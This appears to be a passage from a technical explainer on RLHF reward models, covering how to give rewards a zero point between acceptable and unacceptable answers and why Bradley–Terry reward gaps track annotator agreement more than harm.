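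*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) also compares each answer with a reference answer, but uses the win probability itself as the reward. This removes the offset too. But the probability flattens near 0 and 1, so two answers that almost always lose to the reference get nearly the same reward even if one is far worse.

### Rejecting every answer

Best-of-N sampling picks the same draft if every score shifts by the same offset, but it always picks one. If all sixteen drafts for the fever question recommend either the cold bath or the hourly dose, the parent gets the cold bath, which scores higher. To withhold all sixteen, the system needs a zero point to determine that even the best score is too low.

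Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, measured how often a system accepts an unacceptable winner. They gave their reward model a zero point by including the option of rejecting both answers in its training data. A 270-million-parameter policy continued movie reviews, and a continuation counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier scored it as positive enough. Across 1,000 prompts, the number of unacceptable winners with a reward above 0 rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32 samples, even though average quality improved. When nearly every sample for a prompt is bad, each extra sample is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad one.

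A zero point was therefore not enough, and the cut-off had to rise with the number of samples. Let F(τ) be the share of answers to hard prompts that score τ or less. The chance that all N samples score at most τ is F(τ)^N. Rho and Lee chose τ so that this chance equals F(0), the share that a cut-off of 0 would reject with a single sample. If F(0) is 0.95, the cut-off for 16 samples is the 99.7th percentile of scores. Sampling in two batches of 16, with a check after each, reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63, while the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The test was small and used simulated annotators, and a deployed chatbot's answers would be unacceptable in much more varied ways.

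A developer can also avoid needing a zero point by including a refusal among the candidates. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) does this for legal questions. When the supplied documents don't contain the answer, abstaining is labeled as better than any attempted answer in its training pairs. Rejection then becomes another comparison within a prompt, so any offset cancels. For the fever question, the reward model would only have to rank "please call a doctor or pharmacist" above the cold bath, which it can learn from ordinary comparisons if annotators see that pair.

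## How can a line between acceptable and unacceptable be added?

A developer can give a reward model a zero point by choosing one. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted all rewards by a constant before reinforcement learning so that demonstrations written by its contractors scored 0 on average. PPO then has no large common offset to learn, but this doesn't make 0 the border between acceptable and unacceptable answers. The demonstrations were meant to be good answers, yet many of them must score below 0. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a demonstration set with about 13,000 training prompts, and one constant can't correct a separate offset for each prompt. If the fever demonstration scores −4 and the egg demonstration scores 4, their mean is already 0, so the shift changes neither score.

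Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, use a similar convention during training. They add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

λ × (mean reward of all answers in the batch)²

The researchers added the penalty to stop reward models from overfitting, which they attribute to hidden states whose lengths vary too much. It seems to help. When they trained a policy with an 8-billion-parameter reward model of this kind, its answers became 40% shorter and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat answers, rose by 7%.

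The penalty adds no information about harm, because it pushes every reward in the batch in the same direction by the same amount. In the egg and fever example, the first model's rewards (1.1, −1.1, 1.1 and −1.1) and the second model's rewards (6.1, 3.9, −3.9 and −6.1) both have a mean of 0, so the penalty is 0 for both models if all four answers are in one batch. If a batch contains only the two fever answers, the second model's rewards have a mean of −5, and the penalty raises the scores of two harmful answers.

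### Labelling answers as safe or unsafe

To place the border where people would place it, someone has to judge individual answers. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe how Meta collected such judgements. Annotators who compared two answers for safety also recorded whether each was safe, which sorted the pairs into three bins:

- In 18% of pairs, the preferred answer was safe and the other was unsafe.
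- In 47%, both answers were safe.
- In 35%, both answers were unsafe.

Meta left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. The ordinary loss treats the three remaining bins identically. In the 35% of pairs with two unsafe answers, it raises the reward of the preferred answer relative to the other, just as it does when both answers are safe.

Meta therefore added an auxiliary loss that uses the safety labels. A typical loss of this kind is

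−log σ(s · r(x, y))

where s is +1 for a safe answer and −1 for an unsafe one. It depends on the reward itself, so adding a constant changes it. Its gradient with respect to the bias b in the last layer is −s(1 − σ(s · r)), which is never exactly zero for a finite reward. Training can now adjust b, along with any weight for a feature that both answers share, such as the topic of the prompt.

Touvron and colleagues compared safety reward models trained with and without the auxiliary loss:

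| Measure on Meta's safety test set | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers that scored below 0 (recall) | 73.0% | 90.4% |
| All pairs in the right order | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Pairs with a safe preferred and an unsafe rejected answer | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Pairs with two safe answers | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Pairs with two unsafe answers | 59.5% | 59.9% |

A developer could raise recall without any labels by subtracting a constant from every reward. If the test set had the same mix as the training data, about 44% of its answers were unsafe (half of the 18%, plus the 35%). Subtracting 1,000 from every reward would then give a recall of 100% and a precision of 44%, because the model would flag every answer. Touvron and colleagues report recall at this one cut-off without the precision, so the comparison doesn't show how many more safe answers the new model flagged. Plotting recall against false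 alarms at every possible cut-off would show whether the new model separates safe and unsafe answers better or its rewards have only shifted, since a shift only moves a model along its own curve.

The small gains in ordering can't come from a shift, so the reward model probably also learned something about safety from the labels. But a gain of 0.8 percentage points is much less striking than one of 17.4.

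Some evidence also suggests that rewards track absolute quality. Touvron and colleagues had three annotators rate answers from 1 to 7 and found that both of Meta's reward models were well calibrated against the ratings overall. They concluded that the rewards could be used to judge single answers, even though the models were trained with a pairwise loss. However, an average over many prompts can hide large offsets on individual prompts.

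### A virtual answer on the border

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) builds safety labels into the Bradley–Terry model. Annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

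The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels train a cost model C, which gives higher numbers to more harmful answers. For a pair in which annotators found y₁ more harmful than y₂, the loss is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(y₂))

where s is now +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. Dai and colleagues explain the last two terms by imagining a virtual answer y₀ that lies exactly on the border and has a cost of 0. The Bradley–Terry probability that y is more harmful than y₀ is σ(C(y) − 0), or σ(C(y)), so each label acts as a comparison with y₀. Nobody has to write y₀.

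This also solves the problem of disconnected comparisons. Every labelled answer is now linked to y₀, so all the groups join into one, and fixing the value of y₀ removes the last free constant.

Suppose the cost model assigns a cost of 1.0 to the cold bath and 3.2 to the hourly dose, and annotators have labelled both harmful. The comparison adds 0.11 to the loss and the two labels add 0.31 and 0.04, for a total of 0.46. Subtracting 5 from both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.11 but raises the label terms to 4.02 and 1.95 and the total to 6.08, so training would push the costs back up.

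*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises this design. With k answers to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons and only k labels, so nine answers give 36 comparisons and 9 labels. The paper argues that the comparisons outweigh the labels, and that the less safe of two harmless answers can get a cost that marks it as unsafe. The paper's own model learns only from labelled answers. In one of the paper's examples, this model gave a safe answer a score of 0.05, while the Safe RLHF cost model gave it 0.80, which counts as unsafe.

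The counting argument is weaker than it looks, because each pair in Dai and colleagues' loss adds two label terms and only one comparison term. The two kinds of term don't conflict either, since two harmless answers can both have negative costs and still be ranked, for example at −3 and −1. The misjudged answer still shows that a trained cost model can put the line in the wrong place. Dropping the comparisons would lose information, because a safe/unsafe label doesn't show which of two unsafe answers is worse.

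Dropping the labels is worse, because the plain Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine where 0 falls among the costs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains its cost model with this loss on harmfulness comparisons, yet treats every answer with a cost above 0 as harmful. A high-confidence guarantee that costs stay below a threshold is a guarantee about harm only if the threshold separates harmful answers from harmless ones.

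### Letting annotators reject every answer

Annotators can also mark the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses while they compare them. Rho and Lee add an outside option, "none of these is good enough", to each comparison. They borrow the mathematics from economists' models of how people choose among products when they can also buy nothing.

Suppose an annotator sees J answers. Answer i has a true value v_i, the outside option has a value v₀, and the annotator perceives each value with an independent random error. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of an error below t is exp(−e^−t). The difference between two such errors has the logistic distribution behind the Bradley–Terry model. The annotator picks whichever option seems best. To find the probability that this is option i, take each level t that option i might appear to have, multiply its density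 by the probability that every other option appears worse, and integrate:

P(i) = ∫ e^(v_i) e^−t exp(−S e^−t) dt = e^(v_i) / S

Here S is the sum of e^v over all the options, including the outside one. Now define the reward as R_i = v_i − v₀, which makes the reward of the outside option 0. Dividing top and bottom by e^(v₀) gives

P(i) = e^(R_i) / (1 + Σ_j e^(R_j))

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σ_j e^(R_j))

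where the sums run over the J answers. The 1 in the denominator is e^0, the contribution of the outside option. It stays the same when a constant is added to the other rewards, so the probabilities change and shift invariance is gone. Dividing the first formula by the second and taking the logarithm shows that R_i is the log odds of choosing answer i over rejecting everything. For two answers A and B, the odds of choosing A over B are still e^(R_A − R_B), as in the Bradley–Terry model. For a single answer, the probability of accepting it is σ(R), so a safe/unsafe label is the simplest case of an outside option.

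In the egg and fever example, annotators preferred the first answer nine times out of ten on both prompts. Suppose they could also have rejected both:

| Answer | Share of annotators who chose it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Egg, full instructions | 81% | 2.1 |
| Egg, no cooking time | 9% | −0.1 |
| Egg, reject both | 10% | 0 |
| Fever, cold bath | 9% | −2.3 |
| Fever, hourly adult dose | 1% | −4.5 |
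| Fever, reject both | 90% | 0 |

The gap between the two answers is still 2.2 on each prompt, but the cold bath no longer scores as well as a good recipe.

The zero point depends on the prompt because v₀ does. Rho and Lee expect annotators to be stricter about a factual question than about a creative one. A reward of 0 therefore means "just good enough for this prompt", so answers to different prompts can both have a reward of 0 without being equally good.

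A routine step in data preparation can ruin this zero. If annotators reject everything in 90% of comparisons, an engineer may want to balance the data by resampling until rejections make up only half. Using a result from Manski and Lerman (1977), Rho and Lee show that resampling adds

log(H_i / Q_i) − log(H₀ / Q₀)

to the reward of answer i, where Q is an option's original share of the choices and H is its share after resampling. In this case the answers' shares rise fivefold and the rejections' share falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so every reward rises by log 5 − log(0.5/0.9), or about 2.2. An answer with a true reward of −1.5 would then appear acceptable.

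The model also assumes that the errors for different answers are independent, which is false for near-copies. An answer that annotators would reject half the time has a reward of 0. Showing them two near-copies of it should hardly change how often they reject everything, but the formula predicts that rejections will fall from one half to one third. Rho and Lee consider this tolerable when all the answers respond to the same prompt. It may matter more for a policy that has started to write nearly the same answer every time.

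Collecting this signal need not be expensive, and at least one dataset already had it. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark a pair as "Neither response is valid". According to Rho and Lee, the dataset's creators used the mark only to remove those pairs before training.

### Quality levels and thresholds

An annotator can also place each answer on a short scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to give each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, instead of a single reward. The probability that one answer beats another is then the chance that a rating drawn for the first is higher than one drawn for the second.

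A scale with fixed ends doesn't provide a zero point by itself, because moving both answers up one rating, if there is room, leaves the preference probability unchanged. Training on comparisons alone also pushes the preferred answer towards the top of the scale and the rejected one towards the bottom, even if both are excellent. The paper's remedy is to label answers as good, normal or bad and train the model to concentrate its probabilities in the matching part of the scale. When both answers are bad, the preferred one should rank higher but stay in the bad region. Developers can mix labelled pairs with unlabelled comparisons.

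Across four model sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 percentage points. When one benchmark with known contamination is left out, the average rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points. This small effect is roughly what one would expect, because the benchmarks mostly test whether a model picks the better of several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model could learn the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers perfectly without getting better at that.

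One threshold is enough for a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose noise is fixed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that also learns how much people disagree about each answer. In this model, an answer's value to a randomly chosen person follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. Comparisons determine neither the zero point nor the scale of these values, because adding a constant to every r, or multiplying every r and s by the same positive number, leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

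Fang and colleagues prove that two thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ settle both. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that people value the answer at or above each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve with those probabilities below them. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁

Suppose τ₁ = 0 means "acceptable" and τ₂ = 1 means "good". If 84% of people find an answer at least acceptable and 16% find it good, then z₁ ≈ 1 and z₂ ≈ −1, so s = 0.5 and r = 0.5.

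In the experiments, however, the thresholds were not based on judgments of what is acceptable. Existing preference datasets often lack labels for single answers, so Fang and colleagues scored the answers with another reward model or with ratings from a judge, subtracted the mean, and set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of the centered scores. The resulting reward models and the policies trained on them did better than the alternatives on four datasets in which annotators often disagree. But under this rule a fixed share of answers falls below the lower threshold even if every answer is excellent. If the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, the thresholds are also affected by its arbitrary offsets between prompts. The proof would also apply to thresholds that people set by judging what is acceptable, and those would add the missing information.

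### A better formula or better examples?

These methods change both the loss and the data, so it's hard to tell which helps. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) separates their effects for a related task. ZeroPoint is a small model that reads a text, such as a customer's request, and picks the best option from a list, such as the right support queue. Like reward models, such models are usually trained with shift-invariant losses, so their scores don't show whether even the best option fits.

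Using probabilities instead of raw scores doesn't separate acceptable options from unacceptable ones. If the probabilities of four options must add up to 1, each gets 25% whether all four fit equally well or equally badly.

ZeroPoint adds an empty answer whose score is 0 for every text. Each listed option gets a depth a ≥ 0 and a weight of e^(a/T) − 1, while the empty answer has a weight of e^b. The probability of each choice is its share of the total weight. T and b are learned, but they are the same for every text. An option with a depth of 0 would have no weight, but depths in the released version are always slightly above 0, so many poor options can together outweigh the empty answer. The listed options did so in 22% of the test cases with no correct option. The model abstains when no depth exceeds T log(1 + e^b), which is about 1.17 in the released version. Marín had removed the correct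 option from 30% of the model's training lists, so that the right response was to abstain.

Marín then froze the network that reads the text and trained several output layers on top of it:

| Output layer | Trained on lists where nothing fits? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answer fixed at 0 | Yes | 69.7% |
| Learned "reject" class | Yes | 69.6% |
| Ordinary probabilities with a cut-off | No | 61.3% |

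Most of the benefit came from the examples. The fixed zero had a clearer advantage in an earlier prototype, when Marín tested it on support queues that had never been missing from a training list. With the fixed zero, a text with a correct option scored above a text without one 67% of the time, compared with 47% for the learned class and 50% for guessing. A fixed zero may therefore generalise better to unfamiliar cases, but Marín later replaced this design, and the advantage nearly disappeared in the newer one.

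Offering a way to abstain doesn't ensure that a model will use it correctly. Marín gave several large language models the same lists with "None of these" as an extra option. When no listed option was correct, GPT-6.1 Sol still chose one with a stated confidence of at least 90% in 26.0% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 0.9%.

### A refusal in every comparison

For a chatbot, a refusal is a natural counterpart to the empty answer, and Wang and colleagues used one as their reference answer for harmlessness. If annotators compare every answer with a refusal to the same prompt, a developer can subtract the refusal's reward from the answer's. A positive result means that annotators would usually prefer the answer to the refusal. This requires no new type of label or loss, though adding a refusal to a ranking of four answers raises the number of pairs from six to ten.

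The choice of reference determines what a score of 0 means. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) introduced "contrastive rewards", which are also measured against a reference for each prompt, but the reference is a set of baseline answers sampled before reinforcement learning. The method beat ordinary PPO by about 20% in human evaluations. But if the baseline answers to the fever question all recommend a cold bath, a score of 0 means "as good as a cold bath". A refusal is a better reference here because it is almost always safe.

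Setting the reward of a refusal to zero draws an uneven line between acceptable and unacceptable. Refusing to explain how to boil an egg is useless, so a recipe with a badly wrong cooking time might beat the refusal and still be unacceptable. On a question about a dangerous drug, a curt refusal may beat every candidate response, while a caring one that gives a helpline number sets a higher standard than most people would demand. The zero therefore depends on the prompt, the wording of the refusal, and the instructions to annotators. For example, a refusal to help a would-be serial killer wins if annotators judge harmlessness but loses if they judge helpfulness.

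The reward model also has to be trained on real comparisons between answers and refusals. A developer could take an existing reward model, score "I can't help with that" for every prompt and subtract that score from the answer's score. The offsets would cancel, but if the training comparisons rarely included refusals, the gap between an answer and a refusal would be a guess based on other kinds of text.

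### Distances below the line

Knowing that the cold bath and the hourly dose are both unacceptable doesn't show how much worse the dose is. With an outside option, their rewards of −2.3 and −4.5 reflect how many annotators chose each one. Those shares could be the same if the hourly dose caused a rash instead of liver failure. If no annotator chose the hourly dose, its best-fitting reward would be minus infinity, as it would be for any answer that nobody chose.

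These distances matter in Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they require the average cost plus a safety allowance d to be at most 0. Harmless answers can therefore offset harmful ones. Suppose d is 0 and the costs are −1 for a safe answer, 2 for the cold bath and 6 for the hourly dose. The policy may then give the cold-bath answer once for every two safe answers, or the hourly-dose answer once for every six, so the hourly dose, which is an overdose, counts the same as three cold baths. Raising its cost from 6 to 60 would make it count the same as thirty cold baths, but would lower the cost model's training loss on this pair by only 0.02.

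## Why can a catastrophic answer end up scored much like a mildly bad one?

Raising the penalty for the hourly dose from 6 to 60 barely changes the training loss, for two reasons. The first is statistical. The labels record how often annotators reject an answer, and annotators can reject a trivial mistake as reliably as a fatal one. The second is optimisation. Once an answer scores well below its alternative, the gradient is so small that training almost stops widening the gap, even if the labels would support a wider one. Longer training can reduce the optimisation problem but not the statistical one.

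### Agreement and harm

Suppose a share p of annotators prefer a good answer to a bad one. With many labels, the average loss for the pair is

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

The derivative with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p, which is zero when the predicted probability equals p. The best-fitting gap is therefore the log odds of the annotators' choice:

Δ = log( p / (1 − p) )

The reward gap depends on the share of annotators who reject the bad answer, not directly on how harmful it is. If 99% reject it, the gap is log 99, or about 4.6. If 99.9% reject it, the gap is log 999, or about 6.9. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and the network can represent the true reward, the log odds exactly equal the difference in true reward. But "true reward" here means whatever quantity makes the model fit the choices, and that need not be harm.

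*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two pairs of answers. The answers in the first pair differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second pair, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. The spelling error could even get the larger reward gap. If a wrong dose looks plausible to anyone but a pharmacist, perhaps only 60% of annotators will reject it, and the gap will be about 0.4.

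A trivial difference between two answers can produce a wide reward gap because, as Sun and colleagues showed, the gap measures the difference in quality relative to the spread of annotators' errors. The Bradley–Terry model assumes the same spread for every pair. But when two answers differ by one typo, personal taste has little effect on the choice, so annotators can be nearly unanimous even though the difference in quality is tiny.

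People can judge harm when asked about it, though not always consistently. Annotators for *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, agreed only moderately on how harmful each claim could be (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.451, where 1 is perfect agreement), and less than they did on whether claims were correct. Much of the disagreement was systematic, because some annotators were consistently more sensitive to harm than others. A statistical model could correct for this in the harm ratings, but preference labels don't include such ratings.

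In practice the gap may not measure agreement well either. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair, and measured the average probability that each model gave to the answer it scored higher. For a model trained on majority votes, that average was 0.786 when no annotator had rejected the majority's choice and 0.798 when annotators had clearly disagreed. This is partly to be expected, because majority votes discard dissent. But a model trained on every annotator's label hardly separated the two groups better, with averages of 0.669 and 0.663. On HelpSteer2 the probabilities were slightly higher for pairs with high agreement, as they should be.

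Preference rates of 99% and 99.9% differ by nine dissenting choices in 1,000, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair.

### How the gradient shrinks

For a single label, the loss is −log σ(Δ) and its derivative is

d loss / dΔ = −(1 − σ(Δ)) = −σ(−Δ)

Gradient descent therefore widens the gap at a rate proportional to σ(−Δ), the probability the model still assigns to the wrong choice. In the simplest case, where training moves the gap directly and the labels never conflict, dΔ/dt = σ(−Δ). A gap that starts at 0 then takes time Δ + e^Δ − 1 to reach Δ.

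| Gap | Size of the gradient | Time to reach the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 58 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 408 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 22,035 |

The units of time are arbitrary, but widening the gap from 4 to 6 takes six times as long as widening it from 0 to 4. If the cold bath answer and the hourly dose answer both always lose to the good answer, and training moves their scores equally easily, their gaps follow the same path and are the same size when training ends.

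Roitman describes the shrinking gradient favourably, as "implicit hard-example mining", because it concentrates training on pairs that the model still gets wrong or barely gets right. This makes sense for ranking answers. If the good answer already scores 6 points above the hourly dose, widening the gap won't improve the ranking, and the same computation could instead correct a pair that is still in the wrong order.

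The gradient can be tiny even when the labels support a wider gap. Suppose annotators reject the hourly dose 99.9% of the time, but the reward model has stopped at a gap of 4.6, which corresponds to a 99% rejection rate. Widening the gap to 6.9, which fits the labels best, would lower the average loss by only 0.0067. Correcting a prediction from 60% to 66% on a close call would lower it slightly more.

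If no labels conflict, there is no finite best fit, so the reward gap depends on how long training runs and on the geometry of the data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed this case for linear models in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If some set of weights puts every training example on the correct side, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights grow in proportion to log t, where t is the number of steps, while the loss falls as 1/t. This applies to a reward head trained on a frozen network if no labels conflict. Doubling the number of steps adds about log 2, or 0.7, to the narrowest gaps.

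The weights also converge to a fixed direction, the one that makes the smallest gap as large as possible for weights of a given length. Only the pairs with the smallest gaps determine that direction. If the hourly dose is easy to tell apart from a good answer, its comparisons eventually have almost no influence on the direction, however dangerous that answer is. The ratio between any two gaps then depends on the positions of the hidden states. Real reward models differ because their labels conflict and developers usually train the whole network for one pass. Soudry and colleagues also note that adaptive optimisers, such as Adam, can lead to a different direction.

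### Two policies with different failures

The effect on a policy is easiest to see with the good answer fixed at a reward of 0. Suppose annotators reject a mild failure, such as the cold bath, 99% of the time, and a catastrophe, such as the hourly dose, 99.9% of the time. Their rewards are then −4.6 and −6.9. Now compare two policies:

| | 98% good, 2% mild failures | 99% good, 1% catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
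| Average reward | 0.02 × (−4.6) = −0.092 | 0.01 × (−6.9) = −0.069 |
| Average harm, if a mild failure costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 1,000 | 0.02 | 10 |

The second policy gets the higher average reward, although it does 500 times as much harm. A developer who chose between two versions of a chatbot by average reward would release the one that sometimes recommends the overdose.

To reverse this ranking, the catastrophe would need a reward below −9.2, so annotators would have to reject it at odds of more than 9,801 to 1. For its penalty to be 1,000 times the mild failure's, its reward would have to be about −4,600. The odds would then be a number with nearly 2,000 digits, and no feasible number of annotators could provide evidence for them.

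The problem is less serious at the KL-penalised optimum, which depends on the exponential of the reward. Suppose the reference model produces mild failures 2% of the time and catastrophes 1% of the time. With β = 1, the best policy reduces the ratio of mild failures to good answers by a factor of about 99, and the ratio of catastrophes to good answers by a factor of about 999. Both become very rare, but the remaining catastrophes still do about 50 times as much harm as the remaining mild failures. The ranking of the two policies above matters more when training can't remove both kinds of failure, for example because preventing one makes the other more common.

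Whitfill and Slocum make a similar argument with three prompts. One model fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Another improves the answers to the other two prompts by 0.2 each. The second model wins on more prompts, but the first is far better overall. They prove that no algorithm given only which answer is better in each pair can always pick the best model. They assume that every label reflects one consistent judgement, so the theorem doesn't account for what disagreement among annotators might reveal about how much better an answer is.

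They also found that such trade-offs occur in training. During a DPO run, the overall loss on 100 validation examples fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it started. The algorithm made some answers worse in exchange for improving others, without any data on which mattered more.

### Comparing the two bad answers directly

Asking annotators to compare the cold bath and the hourly dose directly would not fix this. Nearly all would pick the cold bath, but their labels would record only which answer they preferred, not how much worse the other was. The gradient would still fall from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.018 at a gap of 4, as for any other pair. If 99% of annotators pick the cold bath, the best-fitting gap is 4.6, the same as for a spelling error that 99% of them notice.

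The new labels can still improve the scores. With rewards of −4.6 and −6.9, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 91% of annotators will prefer the cold bath to the hourly dose. If 99.9% do, no set of rewards fits all three rejection rates exactly. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best compromise gives the cold bath −4.5 and the hourly dose −10.7. This reverses the ranking of the two policies, whose average rewards become −0.090 and −0.107. But the catastrophe's penalty is still only 2.4 times the mild failure's, although it does 1,000 times as much harm. Chains of comparisons through other answers can reveal more about how strong a preference is, but each label is still only a choice between two answers.

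### Distance between hidden states

The calculations so far assume that training can move every gap equally easily. In a real network, the speed also depends on how differently the network represents the two answers. For the reward head, the gradient with respect to the weights w is

−σ(−Δ) · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected answers. A step with learning rate η therefore widens the gap by

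η · σ(−Δ) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖²

If the network's error is the same on two pairs, but the hidden states in one pair are twice as far apart, a gradient step on the reward head widens that pair's reward gap four times as much.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to the whole network in *When Distance Distracts*. Under a smoothness assumption, the size of the gradient is at most a constant times σ(−Δ) times the distance between the hidden states. They checked this by grouping pairs with nearly the same reward gap, and found that within each group, gradients were larger for pairs whose hidden states were further apart.

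The distance between paired answers also varied by subject on RewardBench, a test of reward models. Safety pairs, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, were far apart. Reasoning pairs were closest together and had the smallest gradients, because a correct program and a broken one can differ by a single character. In one example, the correct program calls a function with j and the broken one uses n.

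In the fever question, a refusal and an hourly overdose look very different, so training would separate them quickly. But the right dose and a fatal dose might differ only in a number, and training might then widen the gap between their scores more slowly than the gap between a polite answer and a rude one. Xie and colleagues didn't test medical doses, but the gradient doesn't compensate for a small distance between answers when the harm is large.

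Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

where μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches. This gives pairs with similar hidden states more weight and very different pairs less. They trained reward models from two language models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, on 80,000 pairs from a collection called Unified-Feedback. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 75.4% to 80.7% for the smaller model and from 71.7% to 76.9% for the larger one.

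The safety results were mixed. Accuracy stayed at 78.0% for the smaller model and rose from 81.7% to 84.2% for the larger one. With a different training set, however, the larger model's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 88.8%. When Xie and colleagues repeated the smaller model's training with five random seeds and half the data, reasoning improved by 5.2 points on average and safety fell by 0.2, which is within the margin of error.

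NormBT removes one arbitrary influence on the size of the gap, but its weights contain no information about harm. If the two answers' hidden states are equally far apart in two pairs, those pairs get the same weight, even if one is about a typo and the other about a fatal dose. Giving more weight to close pairs can also amplify noise, because the answers may be near-copies that the annotator chose between arbitrarily. The regulariser from Hong and colleagues, which penalises a batch's mean reward, does not correct these differences between pairs. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, its accuracy on reasoning was 74.4%, slightly below that of the ordinary loss.

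### Small errors near certainty

When annotators almost always reject two answers, small errors in the predicted rates can reverse their order. Suppose the reward model should predict that the cold bath loses to the good answer 99% of the time and the hourly dose loses to it 99.9%. If the model swaps these figures, each prediction is wrong by less than one percentage point, and the average loss over the two pairs rises by only about 0.01. But the hourly dose now scores above the cold bath, and the predicted share of annotators who prefer the cold bath to the hourly dose falls from 91% to 9%.

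Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyse this sensitivity in general. For answers i, j and k, let p_ik be the probability that annotators prefer i to k. Because odds multiply, p_ik and p_kj determine p_ij, and the sensitivity is

∂p_ij / ∂p_ik = p_kj (1 − p_kj) / (p_ik + p_kj − 2 p_ik p_kj − 1)²

Xu and Kankanhalli give an example in which a dataset shows i beating k 99% of the time and k beating j 2% of the time. A small change in the first probability then moves the prediction for i against j about 22 times as much. If one trained model puts the first probability at 99.99% and another at 98.01%, and both put the second at 2%, their predictions for i against j are 99.5% and 50%. (The paper prints the first figure as 96%, but its own formula gives 99.5%.) Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no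 upper limit as probabilities approach 0 or 1, for any smooth preference model that depends only on differences in score.

Xu and Kankanhalli also tested for a similar effect in a language model by using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on made-up preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the training examples, and the share in which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. No example compared the first animal with the third. The trained models' preference between those two jumped from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. But some large jumps happened where the theory didn't predict them, which they suggest may reflect existing biases in the model or difficulties in optimisation. The experiment therefore supports the general concern more than the exact formula.

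Xu and Kankanhalli see a trade-off between modelling strong preferences accurately and making the model robust. Weakening the strong preferences would make predictions about other pairs more stable, but for harmful answers it would also shrink the score gaps that keep catastrophes rare. They suggest that a developer might accept less stable predictions in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain.

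### Swapped labels

Random labelling errors also shrink wide gaps, and they do so long before they change the order of the answers. If a share s of the labels is swapped at random, a preference rate of p becomes

p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If 10% of labels are swapped, the good answer's win rate falls from 99% to 89.2% against the mildly bad answer, and from 99.9% to 89.92% against the catastrophic one. The best-fitting reward gaps fall from 4.6 to 2.11 and from 6.9 to 2.19, so the two bad answers get almost the same score. Both still rank below the good answer, so accuracy on clean test pairs may not change.

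Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect by swapping labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset with about 160,000 training pairs. Wu trained reward models from DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion, and tested them on pairs with the original labels. By a curve fitted to the results, the mean gap fell to half its original size when 16.3% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy hardly moved over the same range:

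| Labels swapped | Fall in DeBERTa's accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The formula predicts that the gap for close calls will halve when 25% of labels are swapped, and that the gap for pairs on which 99% of annotators agree will halve at only 8%. DeBERTa's result falls between these figures. Gemma's is higher than both, so the formula doesn't fully describe how its gaps shrink. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were wrong even before the swaps.

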